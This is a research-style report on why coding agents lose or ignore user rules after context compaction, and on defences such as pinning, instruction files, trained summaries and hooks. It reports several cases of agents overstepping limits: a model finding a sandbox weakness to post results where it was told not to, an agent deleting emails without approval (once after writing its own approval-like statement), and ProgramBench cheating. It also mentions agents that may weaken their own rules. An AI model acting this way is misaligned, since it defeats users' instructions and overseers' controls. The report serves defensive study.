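Like pinning, re-reading the instruction file gives the agent the original rules rather than a summary of earlier summaries. Summarizing the full history from scratch for every request would also avoid repeated summarization, but *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. At the same input price, reading an 1,800-token instruction file costs less than two cents per call.

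A file is especially useful for a rule with a long list of exceptions, such as customers an agent must not contact. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction endpoint a set of 15,000 items and said the only later questions would be whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. Most rules involve far shorter lists. Reloading 15,000 items would also be impractical, so the root file could instead contain the prohibition and an instruction to search a separate list before each message, although this only works if the agent does the search.

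### Rules nobody wrote down

Re-reading instruction files can't restore an instruction that exists only in the conversation, such as Yue's request to wait for her approval. Salle and colleagues found this loss in more than a third of scope exclusions in the SWE-chat sessions.

Anthropic advises users to add such instructions to CLAUDE.md. As of October 2026, users who ask Claude Code to do this have to name the file. If they only ask it to "remember" an instruction, the agent saves it to auto memory instead.

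Auto memory protects a rule less reliably. It consists of an index and separate topic files. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the agent opens topic files when it thinks it needs them. If the agent puts the ban on touching the production database in a topic file, the context after compaction may contain only a one-line pointer to it. When the index grows too long, Claude Code prompts the agent to merge entries or drop stale ones, so a model is again deciding which rules to keep, much as a summarizer does.

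OpenClaw can run an extra turn before compaction in which the agent saves anything it considers worth keeping, which might include a spoken rule.

Some harnesses also check the summary. *Inside the Scaffold* found in April 2026 that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, prompts the model after compaction to check whether critical information is missing. By September, OpenClaw had a check that blocks a summary from being stored if required headings, pending requests or exact identifiers are missing. The check doesn't cover standing rules, so a summary that omits the user's prohibition could still pass.

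### When the file changes during the run

Re-reading from disk works only if the right file is still there. Coding agents routinely switch branches, and if CLAUDE.md is under version control, checking out an older branch replaces it with an older version, or removes it if the branch predates the file. After the next compaction, the agent would then load the older version or nothing. This follows from the design, and there seem to be no published figures on how often it happens.

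A developer can keep personal instructions in CLAUDE.local.md, a file that sits beside the shared file but outside version control. It exists only in the worktree (one of several working copies of the same repository) where the developer created it, so a new session in a different worktree wouldn't have those rules.

Adding an instruction file can also stop an agent from reading existing rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly from version 2.1.277, but by default it does so only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. A developer who creates a CLAUDE.local.md for personal preferences therefore stops Claude Code from reading the team's rules in AGENTS.md. Similarly, in Codex, a file called AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md in its directory, so if someone forgets to delete a temporary override,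 every later run will miss the usual rules.

If Codex does reuse the text from the start of the run, neither accidental changes nor deliberate corrections to the instruction file during the run will affect the agent. That is probably the better behavior for an unattended run, since nobody is there to notice that the file has changed.

### When the file and the summary disagree

Compaction can drop a user's instruction while keeping an older, conflicting one from a file. Suppose the root CLAUDE.md tells the agent to deploy after every successful test, and the user says during the session, "No deployments until Monday." Before compaction, the agent can read both and see that the user's message is newer. Afterwards, the file returns word for word, but the message survives only if the summary includes it.

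If the summary omits the message, the agent sees no conflict and follows the file. Reloading the file then makes an unwanted deployment more likely, because it restores the outdated permission in full. The same could have happened with the email agent if one of the "be proactive" lines had remained in Yue's instruction files. Reloading the files would have restored that line but not her instruction to wait.

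If the summary does include the user's message, the agent has to choose between two instructions. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily when instruction files contradict each other, and there is little reason to expect it to handle a conflict between a file and a summary better. The summary might say that the user postponed deployments without saying that this overrides CLAUDE.md. OpenClaw also tells the agent that the summary is only a hint, which could push it further toward the file, although that statement is about the startup routine, not conflicting rules.

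Always favoring the newer text wouldn't solve this either, because a summary can contain a rule that nobody gave. An agent that let the summary override the file could then discard a real rule because of an invented one. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) is about such unsupported policies in summaries that agents write for themselves.

The safest remedy is to change the file when the instruction changes. The developer could add "No deployments until Monday, 12 October" to the root CLAUDE.md and delete it afterwards. If the developer forgets to delete the line, the date lets the agent see that it has expired. Claude Code also has a command that looks for outdated and conflicting instructions in files, but it doesn't check the summary.

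No published test appears to have measured how often agents choose the file over the summary, or whether the order of the two in the context affects the choice.

### Length limits

Each harness limits how much instruction text it loads. The token figures below assume four characters per token.

| Text | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, files loaded at launch (October 2026) | 4 MiB per file | Claude Code skips the file entirely |
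| Claude Code, nested files and path-scoped rules, 200,000-token window (October 2026) | 40,000 characters, about 10,000 tokens | The agent gets the beginning and a note to read the rest |
| The same files with a 1-million-token window and recent models (October 2026) | 150,000 characters, about 37,500 tokens | As above |
| Codex, all project instructions together (June 2026) | 32 KiB by default, about 8,000 tokens | Codex stops adding files |
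| OpenClaw, restored sections together (April 2026) | 1,800 characters by default, about 450 tokens | OpenClaw cuts the end |

Few projects will reach 4 MiB, but more could reach the other limits. Codex's loading order makes its limit more serious. It loads general files first and the most specific ones last, so a long root file can leave no room for the rules of the directory where the agent is working. In OpenAI's example, those rules include a ban on rotating API keys without telling the security team.

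These limits are documented, but their effect on safety is inferred from the design, since no study has counted how many rules real projects lose to them. A sensible response is to put prohibitions at the top of the file. Splitting a long CLAUDE.md into imported files doesn't shorten the context, because Claude Code loads the imports in full. Replacing the text with a sentence such as "read the safety rules in this other file" saves space, but the agent then sees the rules only if it opens that file.

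### An agent that can edit its own rules

A coding agent can usually edit its own instruction files, because they are part of the project it works on. Claude Code can add a rule to CLAUDE.md when the user asks, and it writes to auto memory without being asked. An agent could also change a rule by accident, for example while tidying documentation or resolving a merge conflict. Claude Code would then reload the altered text after every compaction as if a person had written it.

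Codex is less exposed within a single run, assuming it keeps the AGENTS.md text from the start of that run. An edit to the file would instead take effect in the next run, when the user may no longer remember what the agent changed.

Version control records such edits, but that only helps if someone reviews them before the next compaction. It is safer to keep the most important rules in a file the agent can't edit. Claude Code supports an organization-wide CLAUDE.md in a system directory, such as /etc/claude-code on Linux, which an agent with ordinary user permissions normally can't change. Making the whole workspace read-only would also work for agents that don't need to edit it, although OpenClaw then skips the turn in which the agent saves memories before compaction.

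None of the compaction studies discussed so far measures how often agents weaken their own instruction files. The risk follows from the permissions these agents have.

### Evidence over several rounds

No published test appears to cover re-reading instruction files over several compactions. In the closest experiment, the simulated inbox, Wang and colleagues repeated the rule after compaction and more than halved the number of sessions with unapproved deletions. Claude Code also restores CLAUDE.md as a user message, so the comparison is useful. But the experiment involved one short rule and one compaction, while a real file contains dozens of instructions and may be reloaded many times. Some sessions still had unapproved deletions, which suggests that reloading a rule doesn't guarantee compliance.

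Two other studies come close to testing re-reading. The five-round test by Zerhoudi and colleagues used real instruction files, but a model condensed them each time, so the result shows what re-reading avoids, not how well it works. Chen's channel test didn't include a file that the harness reloads.

For a root CLAUDE.md, the design implies perfect retention after every round as long as the file is intact. A nested rule would instead disappear at each compaction and return when the agent next touches the folder:

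**share of actions without the rule = actions before the reload / actions between compactions**

If an agent takes 100 actions between compactions and first touches the folder on the sixth, the rule is missing for five of them, or 5%, unless the summary happens to restate it. This gap recurs after every compaction. The GPT models that Salle and colleagues tested averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, so a gap of five actions each time would add up to 75 to 140 actions without the rule. The figure of five is hypothetical, and the real number could be zero if Claude Code also reloads the rules for recent files when it re-reads them.

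## Models trained to compact their own context

Pinning and re-reading both keep a rule's exact wording outside the summary. Trained self-compaction instead relies on the summary to preserve the rule, and aims to make the model write better summaries by training it on tasks too long for one context window. If the training worked well enough, it would preserve a rule that a user mentions in passing halfway through a session, the kind the other two defenses handle worst, without an extractor or an instruction file.

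### What OpenAI said about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens this way and that it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations.

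The announcement says that compaction preserves "the most important context" but doesn't explain how the model learned what is important. It doesn't describe the training method, reward or summary format, or say whether any training tasks included standing rules. Without such rules, a model could be trained on thousands of compactions and never be penalized for forgetting a prohibition.

The published benchmark gains are little evidence of whether trained compaction preserves instructions. The score on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, rose from 66.3% to 79.9%, but the new model also ran at a higher reasoning effort, so the gain can't be credited to compaction training. SWE-Lancer is also scored by testing the finished code, which wouldn't detect whether the agent had ignored an instruction about how to work.

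### What OpenAI's safety documents test

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports no test of whether an instruction survives compaction. Several of its evaluations use compaction, but mostly to measure the model's capabilities. In the cybersecurity tests, for example, OpenAI let the model work across up to ten context windows to avoid underestimating it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, came closest. It reran, with compaction enabled, every task configuration in which at least one attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Performance improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings. The card says that the model sometimes violates rules, as other models do, but doesn't compare violations with and without compaction. It also says that scaffolding (the harness) didn't significantly affect deception rates, but doesn't say whether scaffolding includes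 compaction.

The card also describes training that closely resembles teaching a standing rule. Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a run. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving them alone. On a test of avoiding destructive actions, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex. If some of those edits came before a compaction and the chance to revert them came after it, the training would also have taught the model to mention user edits in its summaries. The card doesn't report whether that happened.

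The most relevant statement, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), came eight months later. It describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt at a task from start to finish), and that training them to remember instructions better kept the model aligned for longer. But the post gives no figures and doesn't mention compaction. Gamage's experiments showed that models also neglect early instructions in long, uncompacted contexts, so the improvement may have little to do with summaries.

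An incident in the same post shows why the difference matters. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could open the pull request. It is unclear from the post whether the Slack instruction was no longer in the model's context, or whether the model could read it but gave the benchmark's instructions more weight. Better summaries would help only if the instruction was missing.

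OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that model doesn't mention compaction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has new tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, and in two of them the test begins just after the model has run into the restriction:

- In the first, a second model that reviews risky commands in Codex has just refused a request. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the refusal, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 5% of attempts.
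- In the second, the agent has just seen a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%.

These results are good evidence about compliance, but the restriction appears near the end of the context, so they can't show whether the model would retain it after two more compactions.

Another test in the card shows how much a model's behavior can depend on having a rule's text in its context. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy that specifies when they must stop and ask the user. On workplace tasks that OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 6.8% without it and 4.3% with it. If compaction removed the policy, the older model would therefore make many more unauthorized transactions and the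 newer one only slightly more.

Training can evidently also protect against compaction by making a model behave well without the written rule. This suits policies that are the same for everyone, which can also go in a system prompt that the harness never summarizes. It can't cover a developer's ban on touching a particular database, because nobody knows about that ban until the session starts.

### How a model learns to write summaries

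OpenAI hasn't published its method, so the best evidence of how such training works comes from other developers' systems. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Salle and colleagues briefly describe several of these systems.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model to summarize its own context as part of reinforcement learning. Because the model writes the summary during an attempt, training can change how it summarizes, just as it changes how it writes code.

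MemAgent uses reinforcement learning to train a model to maintain a fixed-length memory while it reads a long input. Once the memory is full, the model can keep a sentence about a rule only by dropping something else.

ReSum fine-tunes a separate model to write summaries and uses reinforcement learning to adapt the agent to reasoning from them. On that description, the agent's rewards don't train the summarizer, so whether a rule survives compaction depends on the summarizer's own training. If its training summaries leave out prohibitions, it will probably leave them out too.

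In Context-Folding, the agent branches off to do a subtask and replaces those steps with a summary when it finishes. A rule the user gave before the branch should stay in the main context word for word, but a rule the agent finds during the subtask, such as a repository's contribution policy, is kept only if the summary includes it.

Researchers have compared ReSum and Context-Folding with other methods by their accuracy at question answering or web search. An agent can answer a question correctly even if it has forgotten an instruction not to email anyone, so those scores are weak evidence of whether standing rules survive compaction.

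### What the reward pays for

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows why good summaries and retained rules can come apart. Suppose each attempt, called an episode, ends with a score R. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the expected score as high as possible:

**J(θ) = E[R]**

The simplest method for doing this, called policy gradient, moves the parameters in the direction

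**∇J(θ) = E[R × Σ ∇ log π(y | x)]**

Here y is a piece of text the model wrote, x is its context at the time, and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to y given x. The sum covers everything the model wrote in the episode, including reasoning, tool calls and summaries.

Nothing in this formula checks a summary for completeness. A summary becomes more likely if the episodes that contain it tend to score well, and it can affect the score only through what the agent does afterwards. Now compare two summaries that differ only in whether they include a certain rule. The average difference in score between them is roughly

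**value of keeping the rule = p × b × (d × L − G) − c**

where

- p is the chance that the rest of the episode gives the agent an occasion to break the rule,
- b is how much more often the agent breaks it on such an occasion if the summary has left it out,
- d is the chance that the grader notices,
- L is the number of points the grader then deducts,
- G is the number of points that the agent gains by breaking the rule, and
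- c is the cost of the space the rule takes up in the summary.

Training favors keeping the rule only if the result is positive. A fact the agent needs for the task usually meets this condition easily, because leaving it out lowers the score in many episodes. A prohibition may never come up, and the grader may not check for violations at all, in which case d is zero and keeping the rule does not raise the score.

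The value can be negative. On ProgramBench, downloading the original source code makes the task much easier. Suppose that doing so adds 0.3 to the score (G), and that the grader catches one case in five (d) and deducts a full point (L). Then d × L − G is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1. Training on such a task would slowly favor summaries that leave out the ban on going online.

The timing of the score also makes it hard to identify which summary caused a violation. If the first summary drops a rule and the agent breaks that rule after the eighth summary, the simplest version of the method gives the same low score to all eight summaries and to every action in between. Violations are more common when a rule is missing, so the first summary's effect will eventually be detectable, but separating it from other failures takes many episodes.

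### A rule that matters in 1 of 200 episodes

An invented example gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose every training task comes with a ban on touching the production database, but only 1 task in 200 gives the agent a reason to touch it. If the summary has left out the ban, the agent breaks it on 40% of those occasions. If the summary includes the ban, the agent never breaks it. The grader catches every violation and deducts one point, which is as much as the task itself is worth. Breaking the rule gains nothing, and keeping it in the summary costs nothing. Then the value of keeping the rule is

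1/200 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.002 points per episode

By contrast, if leaving out a fact the agent needs, such as which test is still failing, lowers the average score by 0.1 points, the reward for keeping that fact is 50 times as large.

The small reward is also hard to detect. If about half of all episodes succeed, their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Detecting a difference of 0.002 at two standard errors would then take about 500,000 training episodes with the rule in the summary and 500,000 without it. A difference of 0.1 would take 200 of each. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference 50 times smaller takes 2,500 times as many.

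Real training can do better than this, because developers often have a model attempt the same task many times and compare the attempts. On the one task where the ban matters, the attempts that kept it would clearly score higher. But on the other 199 tasks, keeping the ban makes no difference, and if training rewards short summaries even slightly, attempts that leave it out would score higher. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.002 points for the space the ban takes up would outweigh the benefit of keeping it.

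A model might also generalize from rules that matter more often. If it is regularly penalized for forgetting a required output format, it could learn to include anything the user insisted on in the summary. This is the best reason to hope that ordinary training across compactions protects safety rules too. The SWE-chat sessions are a little discouraging, since their summaries kept nearly all feature requirements but lost more than a third of scope exclusions. However, those sessions ran in Claude Code and didn't test any particular training method.

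### Making rules count during training

Developers can change most of the quantities in the formula, and p is the most promising. They can raise it by building tasks in which the user states a rule early, a compaction follows, and the work then gives the agent a good reason to break the rule. If this happened in half the episodes of the invented example, the value of keeping the ban would rise from 0.002 to 0.2, and about 50 episodes of each kind would be enough to show it. OpenAI's simulated user, who makes edits that the model must not revert, would fit this pattern if a compaction came between the edits and the model's later work.

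Raising the penalty is simpler, but an agent that risks a large deduction for touching the production database may learn to avoid everything that looks like a database, including work the user has asked for.

A third option is to have a judge model check whether the summary restates every rule still in force, and to reward the model accordingly. The model would then be scored at every compaction, even if the rule never came up. The designers of a training task also already know which rules it contains. However, the model might learn to satisfy the judge in unwanted ways. It could copy every instruction the user ever gave into the summary, including expired ones, or restate a rule accurately and then break it.

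Even very good training would leave some risk in long runs, which pinning a rule avoids. If a model restated a rule in 99% of compaction rounds, the rule would have about a 75% chance of surviving 28 rounds (0.99 to the 28th power). GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28 rounds at the lowest compaction threshold Salle and colleagues tried.

### Rule loss on ProgramBench

The best public evidence on how recent coding models summarize rules comes from ProgramBench, whose task prompt forbids copying the original program, going online, and submitting anything that isn't an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had each model summarize its own work and counted how many of these three anti-cheating rules each summary left out.

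| Model | Summaries that omitted all three rules | Summaries that omitted at least one | Average number omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

GPT-5.3-Codex is a later model in the same line as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If it was trained similarly, the training didn't lead it to keep these rules.

GPT-5.4's results fit the reward argument best. Its accuracy didn't fall even in runs with 16 or more compactions, so it is good at continuing its work from a summary, yet its average summary left out more than half of the rules. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries kept even fewer rules, and its accuracy began to decline after about eight compactions and was roughly 0.10 below average in runs with 16 or more.

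Salle and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference in the models' accuracy, but the data can't separate them. Newer models may write better summaries, or models with a million-token window may have had more practice at continuing after a compaction.

Summaries also left out more rules with repeated compaction, with the average across the three models rising from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 by the tenth, 2.41 by the fifteenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

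Part of this increase probably comes from a change in the mix of models over later compactions. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. Few of the Claude runs would have reached a tenth compaction, so the later averages mostly describe the two models that lose more rules. But the mix can't easily explain the whole increase. If each model lost rules at a constant rate, an even mix of the three would omit about 1.67 rules at the first compaction, well above the 0.92 that Salle and colleagues found. Individual models therefore seem to omit more rules later in a run.

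### Why this doesn't settle the matter for Codex

These figures come from summaries that three models wrote when prompted by OpenCode, and results with Codex's own compaction could be very different. A model trained on one kind of compaction request may do worse with another, much as GLM-5.1 did well with Chen's summarizing prompt and badly with LangMem's. OpenAI's compaction may also keep the first user message, which contains all three ProgramBench rules.

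The comparison is also somewhat uneven because Claude Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the two GPT models ran at medium. A model that thinks longer before summarizing may well include more, so some of Claude's advantage could come from the effort setting rather than its training.

It is also unclear how much losing the rules changed the agents' behavior. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violating runs broke a rule before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. In the runs with no violation before the first compaction, all 26 later violations were of the ban on going online, so there is no sign that losing the other two rules mattered.

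Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could also lead a model to leave the rule against it out of its summary, because an agent that is already cheating has little incentive to write that rule down. This risk is specific to self-compaction, where the model that is supposed to follow a rule also decides whether the summary keeps it. The comparison between models doesn't support their suggestion, since Claude Opus 4.6 did most of its cheating before its first summary and still restated the most rules. A fair test would have to compare summaries from honest and dishonest runs of the same model.

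### Whether outsiders can read the compacted state

Salle and colleagues could count the rules missing from OpenCode's summaries because those summaries are ordinary text. OpenAI's API instead returns an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so nobody outside the company could repeat the ProgramBench count on it.

Some of the compacted context may still be readable. A sample response in OpenAI's reference documentation shows the user's message in plain text, followed by the encrypted item. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes an earlier version of the documentation for the separate compaction endpoint. According to that version, the endpoint kept all earlier user messages verbatim, and only the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning went into the encrypted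 item.

Together with Bifrost's description of the same output, this is fairly good evidence that the endpoint has worked this way. If it still does, the developer's ban on touching the production database and the three ProgramBench rules would survive every compaction word for word. The protection would come from the fixed handling of user messages, which is a form of pinning, and not from anything the model had learned.

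Relying on this is unsafe for three reasons. OpenAI currently documents only that the output can include items from the earlier context. The evidence is about the separate endpoint, so automatic compaction on the server may differ. In the change to Codex's code described earlier, the manual /compact command left only a summary in the history. However, a developer can easily check the endpoint's behavior in their own application by searching its output for the exact text of a rule the user gave.

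This check doesn't work for rules that arrived in other ways. If the agent read a contribution policy in a tool result, the policy is either inside the encrypted item or lost. An outsider can only ask the agent what rules it is following, or watch what it does. Its answer is hard to interpret because a cautious model may guess that it shouldn't touch a production database even if nothing in its context says so. Asking the same question in sessions where nobody gave the rule would show how often the model guesses.

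Encryption also makes changed or invented rules harder to notice. Untrusted material can influence a summarizer that reads it, whether or not the model has been trained to compact its own context.

### Notes and searchable history

OpenAI has since begun to move away from relying on a single summary. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. It introduces a Codex feature that lets the model keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. The model can also search earlier windows to find a requirement in an old message, even if its notes don't mention it. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for GPT-6 Astra within weeks.

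The announcement also says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to treat a user's mid-task message as a new goal and lose track of earlier constraints. It gives no figures for how many constraints the model keeps, with or without the notes.

Notes should help with losses that build up over time, because a rule written down once stays there until the model edits or deletes the note, much like an entry in CONPACT's registry. But the model still chooses what to write down, so the argument about rewards applies to notes too. If a rule rarely affects the score during training, the model can omit it from the notes as easily as from a summary.

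The searchable history fills this gap only if the agent searches it. If the notes include some restriction on database access, the agent can look up the user's exact words, but it has no particular reason to look if the notes omit the restriction. The harness could run the search itself, for example by checking all earlier user messages for mentions of a database before it lets the agent run a command there.

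## Rules that are present and still broken

Pinning, re-injection and trained self-compaction mainly guard against the loss of rules, but an agent can also disregard a rule that is still in its context. They help with this second problem only insofar as they put a fresh copy of the rule near the end of the context, and agents sometimes break rules they have just read.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues measured both problems in the simulated inbox they built after the OpenClaw incident. The inbox held 460 emails, totaling about 157,000 tokens. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, could list, read, delete and send emails. Its task was to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool worked immediately, without an approval step, so only the instruction protected the emails.

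A script played the user, telling the agent to keep going whenever the agent stopped and never approving a deletion. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b summarized it using the Pi prompt, and the script asked the agent to continue. The researchers made 20 such summaries and continued each with five different phrases, such as "Keep working." They reran all 100 continuations with the rule added to the first message.

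| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

In 28 of the 30 sessions, the summary had dropped the rule. In the session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the summary had also changed the task. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

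Losing the rule from context can't explain the 13 sessions in which the agent deleted emails after the script had restated the rule. In one, the agent wrote its own statement resembling approval and then deleted an email. In another, the agent had evidently taken in the rule, because it asked for confirmation, but it called the delete tool at the same time and eventually deleted eight emails.

The zero in the first row comes from only 20 independent runs, so a true violation rate of up to about 14% is compatible with it. The agent may therefore have broken the rule at least as often before compaction as it did afterwards with the rule restated.

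### Why Chen found no violations

Chen's agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where a judge found it in the compacted context. A simpler keyword check, which covered more models, found violations in about 1% of the 207 runs where the rule seemed to have survived.

A second study supports Chen's result. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, simulated jobs that always had a permitted way to finish. When the context omitted the constraints and a forbidden action was available, the agents took it in 62% of 250 runs. With the constraints restored, they took it in none of 250 matching runs. After compaction, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the constraints and 87% when it omitted them. The researchers chose what to omit, so the 87% doesn't show how often ordinary summaries cause violations.

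In the inbox, by contrast, the agent deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the rule. The 25 sessions come from only five summaries, so the difference between 2 of 25 and 0 of 90 could be chance. The 13 violations with the rule restated are less likely to be.

The choice of model probably isn't the main reason. In CONPACT's free-response test, gpt-oss-120b complied 99.7% of the time when the rule came right after the summary. That test included a rule to show each action and wait for approval, which is similar to the inbox agent's rule. But the model responded only once per test, whereas the inbox agent could delete something at any point in a long session.

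Small risks add up over many actions. If the agent has the same chance h of breaking the rule on each of n occasions, then

**chance of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − h)^n**

If an agent had a 0.7% chance of breaking a rule on each occasion, it would have a 13% chance of breaking it at least once in 20 occasions, which is the rate in the inbox. Chen's test ends after one tool call, so 90 runs at the same 0.7% would produce no violations more than half the time. The two results may therefore be compatible. The jobs in *The Missing Boundary* took several turns, but the forbidden tool became available only late in the run, so those agents also had fewer chances to misuse it.

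Three other explanations are plausible, but they are conjecture, since nobody has tested them in the inbox:

- The summary may have recast the task. If it describes the job as deleting spam, restating the rule leaves the agent with a task that it can't complete without breaking the rule.
- The agent may have taken "Continue." as permission. "Don't act until I tell you to" includes a condition that ends it, and a short prompt to carry on could look like that condition. Chen's spending limit has no such condition.
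- The rule may have faded. The script restated it only once, and the agent could then read tens of thousands of tokens of email before it deleted anything.

Pressure to finish may also have contributed. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) reports that a harness that pushes agents to complete their work raised the violation rate from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. The rate was 41.7% when a simulated user asked questions during the run and 65.3% when the user just delegated the task. The script in the inbox was much closer to a delegating user.

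### Visible rules in long contexts

CONPACT's free-response test can be used to estimate how much of the harm comes from losing the rule in compaction and how much from the model disregarding a rule it can still see. gpt-oss-120b complied in 99.7% of cases with the rule restated, 73.4% with the rule at the start of a full history of about 100,000 tokens, and 31.8% after compaction. Compliance was therefore 68 points lower after compaction than with the rule restated. Since 26 of those points were already lost with the full history in view, disregard accounts for about two fifths of the shortfall by this measure. The share may be lower in real sessions, because each test history joins about seven separate sessions and the model could have taken the rule to belong to an earlier one.

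Agents also overlook rules in much shorter contexts. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 scenarios in which a user sets a task with a safety rule, talks about other things, and later asks the agent to resume the task. The long histories were only about 6,000 tokens, compared with the 100,000 that triggered compaction in the inbox experiment. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule.

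| Model | Long history, rule restated | Long history, rule not restated | Short history, rule not restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 31.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 25.0 | 4.9 |

GPT-5.5 had the problem only when the history was long and the user didn't repeat the rule. Repeating the rule brought the rate back to 1%, so the model could follow it but often failed to apply it to the resumed task. The study didn't include any Claude models or GPT-6 Astra.

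These results seem to conflict with Chen's finding that GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in a context of 5,900 tokens. The likely difference is that in the scenarios by Shen and colleagues, up to 160 turns of other conversation separate the rule from the request, and the agent has to recognize that a rule attached to the original task still applies. A long session that switches between tasks would pose the same problem.

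Gamage's debugging sessions suggest that models stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points kept falling after turn 16 and was down to 20% by turn 25, but the model never omitted the required incident number. This may be because a required phrase appears in each of the model's replies, which reinforces the rule. Obeying a prohibition adds no such reminder, and once the model has broken it, the violation becomes an example to copy.

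The pattern did not hold for every model or rule. By turn 25, Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks had fallen to 53%, but it still followed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time. Qwen 3.5 often omitted a required closing tag even at the start of a session, and Gemma 4 31B broke the bullet-point ban in only two of its 363 trials. All eight rules concerned formatting, so the sessions don't show whether compliance with a ban on deleting files would fall at the same rate.

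Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen. These intervals are based on when compliance falls below 50%, which is far too late for a rule about destructive actions. None of the experiment's three versions repeated the rules, so the benefit of repetition is also an extrapolation. Still, the advice addresses a weakness in how most harnesses use pinning and re-injection. A harness that restores a rule only at compaction can go a whole context window without repeating it. Repeating a 47-token rule every ten turns would add very few tokens.

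Refusals learned in training can also change with context length. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful agent tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but by half according to the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high. Grok's ability to complete even harmless tasks also collapsed at that length, so fewer refusals didn't mean more completed harm. These are older models, and the experiment didn't involve standing rules, but it gives a reason not to rely on trained refusals as a backup in long sessions.

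### Enforcement outside the context

The most direct way to protect against an agent disregarding a rule is to block the forbidden action. Every tool call goes through the harness, so an operator can intervene in several places. A permission check compares the call with a list of allowed and forbidden actions. A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before every tool call, and it can inspect the call and block it. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach while it runs.

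None of these depends on the context, so compaction can't remove them. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends hooks for anything Claude Code must block. Organizations can also set permission rules that their developers' copies of Claude Code enforce, and Anthropic advises them to use the organization-wide CLAUDE.md only for guidance. A developer can start a session with all CLAUDE.md files turned off, including the organization's.

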